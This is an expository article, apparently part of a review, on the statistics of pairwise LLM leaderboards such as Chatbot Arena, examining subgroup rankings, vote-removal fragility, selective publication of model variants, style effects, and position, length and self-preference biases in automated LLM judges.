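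A 57% win rate is still a slim lead, so the paper is right that a global ranking does little to predict which model will win a single vote. The same is true of any ranking of similar models.

### Do language groups disagree?

The paper also claims that the near-even results come from mixing groups that each have clear preferences. It tests this by fitting 388 separate Bradley-Terry rankings, one for each language, language family, task or combination of these with at least 50 votes. Scores in the language rankings are spread up to a hundred times as widely as in the global ranking, which the paper takes as evidence that people who share a language agree with one another.

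Small groups would produce wide spreads even if their members voted at random. Linking 52 models into one network takes at least 51 compared pairs, so a group of 50 votes can't do it. If all 52 models took part, each would appear in fewer than two votes on average. An average model in two comparisons wins both about a quarter of the time. It then has no finite score, like the school essays that won every comparison, and the software stops at some large number.

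The size of the effect also points to this explanation. A hundred times the global spread would be about 27,700 points, or odds of $10^{69}$ to one that the best model beats the worst, which no group of voters could supply enough evidence to support.

The paper compares the language groups with random groups of votes, which have narrower spreads. This would answer the objection if the random groups were as small as the language groups. But the paper also tests each group's ranking on the same votes used to fit it, and a ranking with 51 free numbers can match 50 votes very well even if it can't predict other votes.

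Its limitations section shows how thin the data can be. In Italian creative writing, one vote pattern puts a Llama 4 model above GPT-4.1 mini, and another puts OpenAI's o3 above an Amazon Nova model. Nobody compared a model from the first pair with one from the second, yet the fitted ranking orders all four.

Five rankings together "cover" over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A vote counts as covered if any of the five gave the actual winner a high enough chance. This test is very easy to pass, because a ranking with widely spaced scores and the same ranking in reverse would together cover every vote, even if people had voted at random. One of the paper's sets of five combines Thai votes with Dutch creative prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian questions on specialist knowledge.

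Among the 15 languages with the most votes, the same model can rank near the top in one and well down the list in another, which is still some evidence of real differences between languages. The more dramatic cases are weaker evidence. Grok 4 ranks last in Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa, but that version dates from July 9, 2025, and the votes end the same month, so it probably received only a handful of votes in that group.

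Rankings probably differ by language, since models vary in how well they write each one, but these results don't measure how much. A better test would fit a separate ranking for each language with many votes, using half of that language's votes, then check whether it predicts the other half better than the global ranking does.

### What people ask about

There is firmer evidence that rankings vary with subject matter. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the prompts from the same Arena release into 53 categories and ranked the models by win rate in each. They then measured the rank correlation between each category's ranking and the overall one, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and for servers and storage, but only 0.70 for web page programming and 0.60 for data processing.

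None of the eight Claude models in the dataset made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Its 82% win rate there has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Chance can't plausibly explain a win rate that high, even though Jung and colleagues looked at thousands of combinations of model and category.

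About 30% of the prompts concern programming, and that share can decide which model in a pair ranks higher. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes on programming and 45% of votes on everything else. A then wins 49.5% of all votes and ranks below B, but it would win 52.5% and rank above B if half the prompts concerned programming. A held-out check would confirm whichever order the site's mix of prompts produced.

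Some prompts mostly add noise. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 that were only greetings, such as "hi there", yet voters still picked a winner 79% of the time. Another 205 were questions about how many r's there are in "strawberry".

### The same win rates from different voters

Even exact win rates for every pair of models can't show whether a ranking serves most people or leaves a large group out. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two imaginary populations choosing among six models, A to F.

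In the first population, 60% of people rank the models A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. In the second, people hold ten different rankings, but everyone's favorite is A, B or C, and everyone puts F fourth. In both populations, the alphabetically earlier model wins every pair by 60 to 40. The Bradley-Terry ranking is therefore A to F in both, and pair-level agreement is 100% while vote-level agreement is 60%.

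Anyone in the second population who tries only the top three models will find their favorite among them, but 40% of people in the first will find only the three models they like least. An analyst needs several votes from the same person to tell the populations apart, and Arena's public data don't identify voters.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability, under which no more than $1/k$ of users may prefer any single excluded model to everything in the top $k$. The first population's top three fails this standard because 40% of users prefer F to A, B and C, which is more than the one-third limit.

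To test whether this matters in practice, the study simulated users ranking the top 20 models in the 2025 Arena release. Each user's ranking varied randomly around the Bradley-Terry ranking for one of the 20 largest prompt categories. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the global ranking failed the standard at the top four and top five. With moderate scatter it failed only at the top five, and with wide scatter it never failed.

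The failures depend on the assumption that each user has a single fixed ranking and belongs to one category, so that a programmer, for example, asks only about programming. This can't be confirmed from the votes. Real users ask about many things, so fewer of them may be left without a suitable model than the simulation suggests. Two alternative ranking methods met the standard in every simulation, but they require each user to answer a series of comparisons chosen by the site, which is much more than a typical visitor provides.

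### Two votes at the top

A ranking can also be fragile when all voters want the same thing. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. Both models involved were GPT-4 previews, one from November 2023 and the other from January 2024.

Trying every pair of votes would mean fitting the scores more than 1.6 billion times. Huang and colleagues instead estimate how far each vote pulls the gap between two models' scores. If the other scores stay fixed, removing a loss raises a model's score by roughly

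$$\frac{p}{\sum p_k(1-p_k)}$$

where $p$ is the chance of winning that the scores gave the model in that vote, and the sum runs over all the votes it took part in. The most influential losses are therefore the most surprising ones. The full method also allows for changes in the other scores. It sorts the votes by influence, removes the top few and refits the scores to confirm that the order really changes. This can miss a fragile ranking, but it can't report one that isn't there.

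In the two votes, the January preview lost to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, both much weaker models. One voter had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for ideas for C++ projects. The paper is inconsistent about which preview was ahead at first, but it must have been the November one, since removing the January preview's losses can only help it.

This result shows that the two previews were nearly tied. Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the votes 100 times, and the leader stayed in front in 77 of those trials. Removing 1% at random typically shifts a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error. A lead that survives 77% of the time is therefore only about 0.07 standard errors, which is almost no evidence that the leader is better.

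The rest of the ranking is largely unaffected. Swapping first and second place changes one of the 2,016 pairs among 64 models, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.999. A head-to-head check on the whole leaderboard would give almost the same result for either order. When Huang and colleagues removed every match involving the runner-up, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader.

Removing the votes that most affect a ranking is a harsh test, so a small number can be enough to change it. If a model's 2,000 votes give a sum of 400 in the formula above, its score has a standard error of 0.05 in log-odds, and a lead of 0.10 would usually count as significant. Removing one loss that had only a 10% chance of happening raises the model's score by about 0.00225. If the model were 0.10 behind, removing about 44 such losses would therefore put it in front.

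The number of votes that must be removed to change the top model grows only with the square root of the total, so larger datasets look more fragile when that number is given as a percentage of all votes. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team, while changing the top model on MT-Bench required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because of its expert voters and carefully written questions. It also has only six models and a wider gap at the top, which could explain much of the difference.

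Arena also publishes rankings in which models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a place. Changing which models shared first place took 29 votes instead of two. Reporting near-ties as ties is sensible but doesn't remove the problem, because some model will always be close to the edge of the group.

### Publishing the best of several variants

The leaderboard depends on which scores are published as well as on how people vote. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several unreleased models privately and publish only their preferred model's score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

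As Messing's example of 27 variants showed, picking the best of several equal ones raises the published score by luck alone. When a model wins about half its votes, its score has a standard error of roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of decisive votes. The highest of 27 equally good variants will on average be two standard errors too high. The table shows the expected gain in points:

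| Equal variants tested | 300 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 10 | 31 | 10 |
| 27 | 40 | 13 |
| 50 | 45 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues submitted the same vision model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the real site twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The confidence intervals of about 21 points on either side imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score, so two identical copies should differ by 12 points on average. The 17-point gap is unremarkable, but a company that could publish only the higher score would benefit from it.

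*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports larger gains from simulation, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary width and had nothing to do with real Arena data. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the disputed plot, reports that simulating 50 identical submissions produced negligible differences, an order of magnitude below the claimed gain.

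The critics are about right for identical variants with thousands of votes, as the last column of the table shows, but companies test variants that differ. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Suppose the true strengths of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each score has a standard error of 10. The winner's published score would then be about 45 points above the average variant, with 36 points due to greater strength and 9 to luck.

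The Decoder reports that Arena's operators defend pre-release testing as a legitimate way to find the variant that people like best. They reasonably argue this, since users do get a model that Arena voters prefer. But the testing is unfair to a company with one attempt, which competes against the best of 27, and readers of the leaderboard can't tell.

Comparing the chosen variant's score with the original votes can't show how much of it is luck, because the fitted scores always reproduce each model's actual number of wins, including the lucky ones. Holding out a random sample of those votes doesn't help either if the company chose the variant using all of them, because the held-out votes were part of the lucky result.

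Votes cast after the choice aren't affected by this luck. A variant with a 13-point lucky lead over an equal rival should win 51.9% of new votes based on its score, but it will win about 50%. By Lee's rule, telling these two rates apart takes about 7,500 new decisive votes between the variant and its rival. If the site adds new votes to the old ones instead of starting a new count, the lucky part of the lead shrinks gradually and would be about half as large after another 3,000 votes.

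### Unequal exposure

Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others. Google and OpenAI each had a model that appeared in 34% of battles on its peak day, while the peak for any model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Unequal sampling doesn't by itself bias Bradley-Terry scores (see the section on adaptive pairing), but it makes some scores more precise than others. A score based on ten times as many votes has a standard error about a third as large.

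Uneven sampling also affects what a pooled agreement figure measures. On a day when one model takes part in 34% of battles, about a third of vote-level agreement depends on how well the ranking places that model.

The two sides also disputed how much exposure open models received, but their figures are close. LMArena objected to a claim that open-source models made up 8.8% of the total, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. In the current version of their paper, Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that make only their weights public, or 38.6% combined.

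More exposure also gives a company more prompts from Arena users, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A model trained this way could keep winning new Arena votes, unlike a variant that scored well by luck.

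### What sways voters

Arena voters often prefer correct answers, but correctness isn't the only thing that affects their votes. Jung and colleagues examined 2,143 votes on mathematics problems where two AI graders agreed on whether each answer was correct. In 23% of these votes, exactly one answer was right, and voters picked it 74% of the time. When both answers were right, voters still chose a winner 56% of the time.

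Presentation probably accounts for some of these choices. Arena's style control, which LMSYS introduced in 2024, adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_i - s_j + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the difference in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and $\gamma_f$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning.

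*What Wins a Vote?* applies this method to the French Compar:IA arena and adds measures of language. The next table shows four of its estimates, each with the other features and the models' identities taken into account. It also converts them into the win rate of an otherwise even contest and into points:

| One standard deviation more of | Change in odds of winning | Win rate | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
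| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% | 27 |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% | 18 |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% | 14 |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% | 11 |

These effects are small for a single vote but large compared with the gaps between leading models. Arena's top ten models are all within 26 points of each other. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th on Compar:IA and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. In July 2026, switching on style control on the site's live leaderboard, which uses different data and its own adjustment, moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st.

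Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the analysis of formatting alone, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, and 7% higher odds when they voted after several. Perhaps voters rely less on appearance once they have seen more of each model. But voters also decide whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

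It's unclear whether adjusting the ranking for formatting makes it better. Bold text may win votes because it looks impressive, or because it makes a good answer easier to use. Models with higher raw ratings also format more, with a correlation of 0.60, so the adjustment may remove some real differences in quality. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of benchmark results and the adjusted ranking had 0.70, a difference well within the margin of error. To separate the two explanations, an arena would have to show people the same answers with and without formatting.

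A head-to-head check helps little in choosing between the two rankings, because their favorites differ only in pairs that account for 5.3% of the votes. Even if the raw ranking's favorites won 55% of those votes, it would match only half a percentage point more of all votes than the other ranking. The check also favors the raw ranking, because the votes still include the effect of style.

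## Experiments with automated judges

Suppose an automated judge compares three equally good models. Model A writes longer answers than B, and B writes longer answers than C by the same amount. Each difference of this size adds 0.8 to the log-odds that the judge picks the longer answer. A then beats B 69% of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 83% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model fits these results perfectly, with scores of 1.6, 0.8 and 0, which put A 278 points above C on the Elo-style scale. Pair-level agreement is 100%, and vote-level agreement is 73.7%, exactly as expected from the scores. The ranking measures only length, but a more careful check would find no cycle or misfit, and new judgments from the same judge will confirm the order.

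Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that more comparisons can't solve this. If $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ its length and $c$ the judge's preference for length, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

$$(\theta_i + c\,x_i) - (\theta_j + c\,x_j)$$

The comparisons determine only the sum $\theta + cx$, where $\theta$ is a model's quality, $x$ is the length of its answers and $c$ is how much the judge favors length. The results in the example would be the same if each model were 0.8 better than the next and the judge ignored length, or if each were 1.2 better and the judge penalized length by 0.4. In 48 sets of real judgments, changing $c$ and refitting the qualities left the fit exactly as good, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

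A bias is easier to notice when it affects different pairs differently. Suppose the judge instead adds 0.8 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. If the software always shows A before B, B before C, and C before A, the three results form a cycle. If it shows the answers in alphabetical order by model, the model shown first wins 69% of the time in all three pairs. The ranking A, B, C then passes the pair-level check, but the fitted scores predict that A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 63% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. About 230 judgments per pair would be enough to detect this misfit nine times in ten.

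### Answer order

Researchers have known about the main biases of automated judges since at least 2023. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the 2023 MT-Bench paper found that these judges agreed well with people but were biased by an answer's position, its length and whether they had written it themselves.

To measure position bias, researchers give a judge the same two answers twice, reversing their order the second time. If the judge picks the same position both times, its verdict has flipped from one answer to the other. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports flip rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 when judges had to name a winner. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test on answers containing advertising, eight judges averaged 31% on a similar measure that also counts changes to and from a tie. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge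 for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) gives 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on one set of long texts.

Some of these flips are due to chance. A judge that has no position bias and picks the better answer with probability $p$ each time flips with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half, the rate for a judge that tosses a coin. The 78.7% flip rate must therefore involve a strong position bias, but the 24% rate could come mostly from pairs of answers close in quality.

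The direction of the inconsistent verdicts helps distinguish position bias from indecision. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined such verdicts on news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 of them. It picked whichever summary came second both times in 794, and whichever came first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, with 68 favoring the second position and 38 the first, which looks much more like indecision.

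A judge can behave differently on different tasks. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found almost no position bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 when it compared short factual answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the first answer by 1.42 in log-odds, so the first of two equally good answers would win 81% of the time. Both estimates are rough because they come from three sets of 30 answers.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the net effect of position for 21 judges on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of verdicts for the first position was within 0.2 percentage points of one half, while Qwen 3 8B's was 19.2 points away. Small and cheap models generally did worst.

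Testers usually deal with position bias by judging each pair in both orders, but they combine the two verdicts in different ways. Suppose one model has a real advantage of 0.8 in log-odds and the judge favors the first position by 1.42. The better model wins 90% of the time when its answer comes first and 35% when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, its head-to-head win rate depends on the method:

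| Method | Better model's win rate | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without position bias | 69% | none |
| Average of both orders | 63% | none |
| Win only if both orders agree | 83% of decisive results | 62% |

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses the last of these methods. All three put the same model ahead, so the choice of method doesn't change the ranking. But as with ties, observed and predicted win rates must be calculated using the same method.

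### Length

Judging each pair in both orders does not correct a bias towards longer answers, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested this with answers assembled from true and false statements, adding to some of them elaboration that sounded authoritative but contained no information. Five cheap judges were clearly biased towards elaboration. With these judges, a majority vote over both orders found 61% of the best answers, no more than when position bias was ignored, while a correction for length found 85%.

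The estimated preference for the elaborated version, in log-odds, was 1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, so the 0.8 in the opening example is realistic for a cheap judge. The estimate was −0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8, though the Opus figure came from a single set of answers. These estimates are meaningful only because the researchers made elaboration unrelated to quality.

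When two answers had the same content, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate one every time, but it penalized obvious filler. Its choices apparently depend more on how substantial an answer looks than on how long it is.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests separately whether judges prefer longer answers and whether they prefer more complete ones. The judges compared an answer with a padded version of itself, and a complete answer with a shortened one. Three of the four judges tended to favor padding, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude slightly disfavored it, at −0.12. All four picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so a judge can recognize a more complete answer and still favor padding.

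The best-known correction for answer length is length-controlled AlpacaEval, from 2024. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, an automated judge compares each model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. Like Arena's style control, the length-controlled version estimates the effect of length, then predicts what the judge would choose if the answers were equally long.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) report how much this helps. Of the 190 possible pairs among 20 models, AlpacaEval ordered 155 the same way as Chatbot Arena without the correction and 173 with it. But the Arena leaderboard they used also adjusts for style, so some of the improvement probably comes from applying a similar adjustment to both rankings.

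The correction can estimate an effect of length because a model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. But it assumes that a model's longer answers aren't better than its shorter ones. If they are, it also removes some of the difference in quality. On a set of news summaries where people tended to rate longer ones higher, the share of the best summaries that Xu, Zeng and colleagues recovered fell from 52% to 43% when they corrected for length.

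A better way to measure the bias is to write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare the versions. The quality terms then cancel, leaving only the judge's preferences for length and position. With 40 pieces of content, each in two versions, Xu, Zeng and colleagues could estimate the length preference from the comparisons alone.

### Models judging their own family

A judge may rank answers from its own model family highly because they are better or because it is biased toward them. *Who Judges Matters* cites earlier work showing that simple differences in scores can conflate the two. Researchers can separate them by having several judges rate the same answers.

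*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and then rank all eight answers, including their own. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Seven of the eight judges favored their own answers even when the instructions gave no grading criteria.

The 1.27-place difference is larger than each judge's departure from a neutral ranking, because the judges used for comparison favor their own families too. If a judge moves its own family's two answers up by $x$ places each, the other six must fall by an average of $x/3$. If judges from all families do this equally, the difference between own-family and other judges is $4x/3$, so a difference of 1.27 means that each judge moves its own family's answers up by about 0.95 places.

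*Play Favorites* (2025) found that, after controlling for answer quality, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. Claude and GPT judges also favored other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. This bias could matter when two models are close, since a score difference of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be about as large as the self-preference.

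With a single judge, the head-to-head check can't detect self-preference, just as it can't detect the length bias in the opening example. If the judge gives models from its own family a bonus of 0.3 in log-odds, their Bradley-Terry scores each rise by 52 points, which fully accounts for the bonus. Some studies avoid the problem by comparing only answers from the same model. For example, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* compares search setups that all use GPT-5.1 to write the answers.

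### How often judges contradict themselves

Judges also break transitivity, and the head-to-head results can reveal this without any outside criterion. Xu, Ruis and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare groups of three models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Each judge compared each pair of answers four times, twice in each order. The researchers averaged the judge's probabilities and counted anything from 47.5% to 52.5% as a tie. They then repeated the analysis without ties. The table shows the share of prompts on which a judge contradicted itself:

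| Three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best far ahead, others close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Best two close, worst far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Most of the contradictions disappear without ties. For GPT-4-Turbo, contradictions fall by 66% when all three models are close and by 94% when the models are far apart.

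Ties can produce contradictions even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose three answers have qualities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the judge always calls a tie when the difference is below 0.5. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third. Under the researchers' definition, this is a contradiction.

A low rate of contradiction doesn't show that a judge is good, either. If coin tosses decided three verdicts, they would form a cycle 25% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts did so less than 2% of the time when ties weren't allowed, yet on over 96% of prompts, the order of the answers changed at least one of its three verdicts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that, once averaging had removed this position bias, other fixed biases, such as length bias, decided the results and made them transitive. They didn't test this, but if they are right,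 it is a real case of the opening example.

A change that reduces one kind of inconsistency in a judge can increase another. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before choosing among three close models, the number of prompts on which answer order never mattered rose from 217 to 301, but the number of cycles also rose, from 23 to 47.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, also found that contradictions came mainly from ties and close pairs. Six small judges compared 200 school texts and 200 student essays that people had already rated. Brocai and Becker counted a verdict as a tie if it flipped when the two texts swapped places. They found no strict cycles, and nearly all the contradictions consisted of two ties and a win. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap in 96% of the pairs that people had rated furthest apart, but in only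 66% of the closest pairs.

These flips had little effect on the accuracy of the rankings. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano in 78%, but their rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs and 0.56 with consistency on all pairs. The second correlation isn't statistically significant with so few combinations.

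In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood by the score gap between the two items, so a reversal between closely scored items barely affects the fit. This is less reassuring for a leaderboard's top ten, where nearly all pairs are close. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more there.

Contradictions also tend to average out over many prompts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates of their 20 models. When they used only one of the four calls for each comparison, three of the models formed a cycle.

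In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) studied cycles in the choices of three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models chose which of two homeless households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should treat first. The share of triples that formed cycles stayed about the same as the researchers included more cases, whereas it falls towards zero in the version of the Bradley-Terry model they used for comparison.

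The comparison model spaces items equally, so each new item widens the range and most triples become easy to order. The experiment instead drew random subsets of a fixed group of cases, which keeps the expected share of cycles the same as in the whole group, whatever the judge does. The contrast therefore isn't evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. Because the expected share stays the same, a tester can estimate it from a small random sample before running a full ranking.

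Pokharel and colleagues' comparison of the three judges is more informative. They also measured how well each judge's ranking agreed with a second one built from a different sample of pairs. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen had the most repeatable rankings on all four, but also the most cycles on three. The researchers note that their measures can't detect a perfectly consistent bias. For example, a judge that always put the cases in alphabetical order would get a perfect result on both.

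### Why extreme anchors separate models poorly

Contradictions matter more when a benchmark compares every model with a single anchor, because there are no results against other opponents to balance an odd one. Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the anchor in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. This is a strict test, since one model that moves up several places changes the rank of every model it passes.

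A full round robin, in which every model is compared with every other, agreed slightly better with Chatbot Arena than comparisons with the usual anchor did. With length control, the round robin ordered 177 of the 190 pairs the same way as Chatbot Arena, compared with 173 for the anchor. Without length control, the figures were 160 and 155. Controlling for length therefore made much more difference than replacing the anchor.

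The anchor itself can be a good or bad choice. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* measured this with its five judges' full round robins of 22 models, 866,250 comparisons in all. For each judge, the study used only the comparisons with one anchor, ranked the models again, and repeated this for all 22 anchors. The table converts the reported values of Kendall's tau into the number of model pairs, out of 231, that the anchor ranking and the same judge's round robin ordered differently:

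| Judge | Best anchor | Average anchor | o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6 | 13 | 39 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5 | 15 | 27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 | 11 | 21 |

OpenAI's o3 was the worst anchor for every judge. It was also the strongest model in the round robin judged by DeepSeek-V3. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, Kendall's tau was 0.957 for the best anchor and 0.818 for o3.

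A strong anchor works badly because it beats nearly every other model. On any one prompt, the anchor can separate two models only if they get different results against it. If the anchor beats 11 of the other 21 models and loses to 10, it separates 110 of their 210 pairs. If it loses to only one, it separates 20, and if it beats them all, it separates none. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. A very weak anchor also separates few pairs, because it loses to nearly every other model.

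The Bradley-Terry model can be used to estimate how many more prompts a strong anchor requires. Two models 50 rating points apart would win 53.6% and 46.4% of comparisons against an anchor halfway between them, a difference of 7.2 percentage points. Against an anchor 400 rating points above that midpoint, they would win 10.4% and 8.0%, a difference of only 2.4 percentage points. The margin of error also shrinks at such low win rates, but by less, so the strong anchor needs about three times as many prompts as the halfway anchor. Even the halfway anchor needs about four times as many judgments as a direct comparison of the two models.

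The judges in the study could also mark a win as slight or clear, which helps to separate models on the same side of the anchor. But two models still got different verdicts on only 45% of prompts with o3 as the anchor, and on 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor. Suppose one of two models does better on 55% of the prompts that separate them. Detecting this takes about 617 such prompts (with 80% power in a one-sided test). The benchmark would therefore need about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the anchor or 1,010 with o3 Mini, and it has only 750.

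The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model in DeepSeek-V3's round robin, was among the worst anchors for three judges but better than average for both GPT-OSS judges. Judges also differ on which models are weak, and one may rank a model near the bottom while another ranks it nearer the middle.

A tester can check an anchor with a small trial. In the study, trials with 10 prompts and at least eight models gave shares of informative results that had a correlation above 0.91 with the shares from the full data. The right anchor depends on the models being compared, so a leaderboard of only the strongest models needs a strong anchor.

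Another option is to use several anchors of different strengths. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, compares each new model with 20 fixed anchors. The anchors' win rates range from 2.5% to 96%, so most new models will have some anchors close to their own level. Testing a model on 70 texts takes 1,400 judgments and costs about $7. Adding a model never changes the scores of earlier ones. But the anchors date from mid-2025, and a model much better than all 20 would face only weak opponents.

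Xu, Ruis and colleagues match each new model with opponents whose current scores are close to its own. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes five matchups instead of 20, and the resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from a full round robin.

### Adding and weighting judges

None of these designs removes a judge's own bias. Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. For example, suppose four judges come from four families and each gives its own family a bonus of 0.3 in log-odds. Averaging their verdicts gives each of the four families a bonus of about 0.075, which cancels when their models are compared with each other. A model from a fifth family is still rated about 13 Elo points too low, because no judge gives it a bonus.

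However, judges' mistakes often overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine judges 1,000 classification questions with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, although fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the earlier formula for correlated votes, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The correlation may differ when judges compare open-ended answers.

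Judges can also disagree because they notice different things. In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a correct but terse piece of code with a polished one that has a fatal bug. In their example, a coding expert prefers the correct code 62% of the time, while two general judges prefer it only 15% of the time. The correct code's pooled win rate is 31%, so the buggy code ranks higher.

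Yu and colleagues' method gives each judge its own scores, then splits those scores into a shared ranking and a pattern of disagreement. In this example, the shared ranking still puts the buggy code first, but the analyst can see that the expert disagrees.

The method's protection against a large biased source is limited. Yu and colleagues took four datasets and added a source that always favored one group of models and made about as many comparisons as all the other judges together. The table shows the rank correlation between the rankings before and after:

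| Dataset | Separate scores for each judge | Ordinary pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| MT-Bench | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.62 | −0.26 |
| In-house data | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The new method did better on the three public datasets, but only on UltraFeedback did much of the original ranking survive.

A simpler approach gives more weight to the judges that seem more reliable. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, assume that judge $k$ prefers $i$ to $j$ with log-odds

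$$\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sigma_k}$$

and estimate the scores and each judge's $\sigma_k$ together, without human labels. A judge with a small $\sigma_k$ draws sharp distinctions that fit the common ranking, so it has more influence on the result. Judges that contradicted themselves less often generally got more weight.

On news summaries, eight small judges weighted this way produced rankings with an average correlation of 0.505 with human scores. An unweighted Bradley-Terry fit to all the judges gave 0.494, and averaging their probabilities gave 0.452. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, did about as well as the weighted panel, at 0.504, but a tester without human labels wouldn't have known which judge was best.

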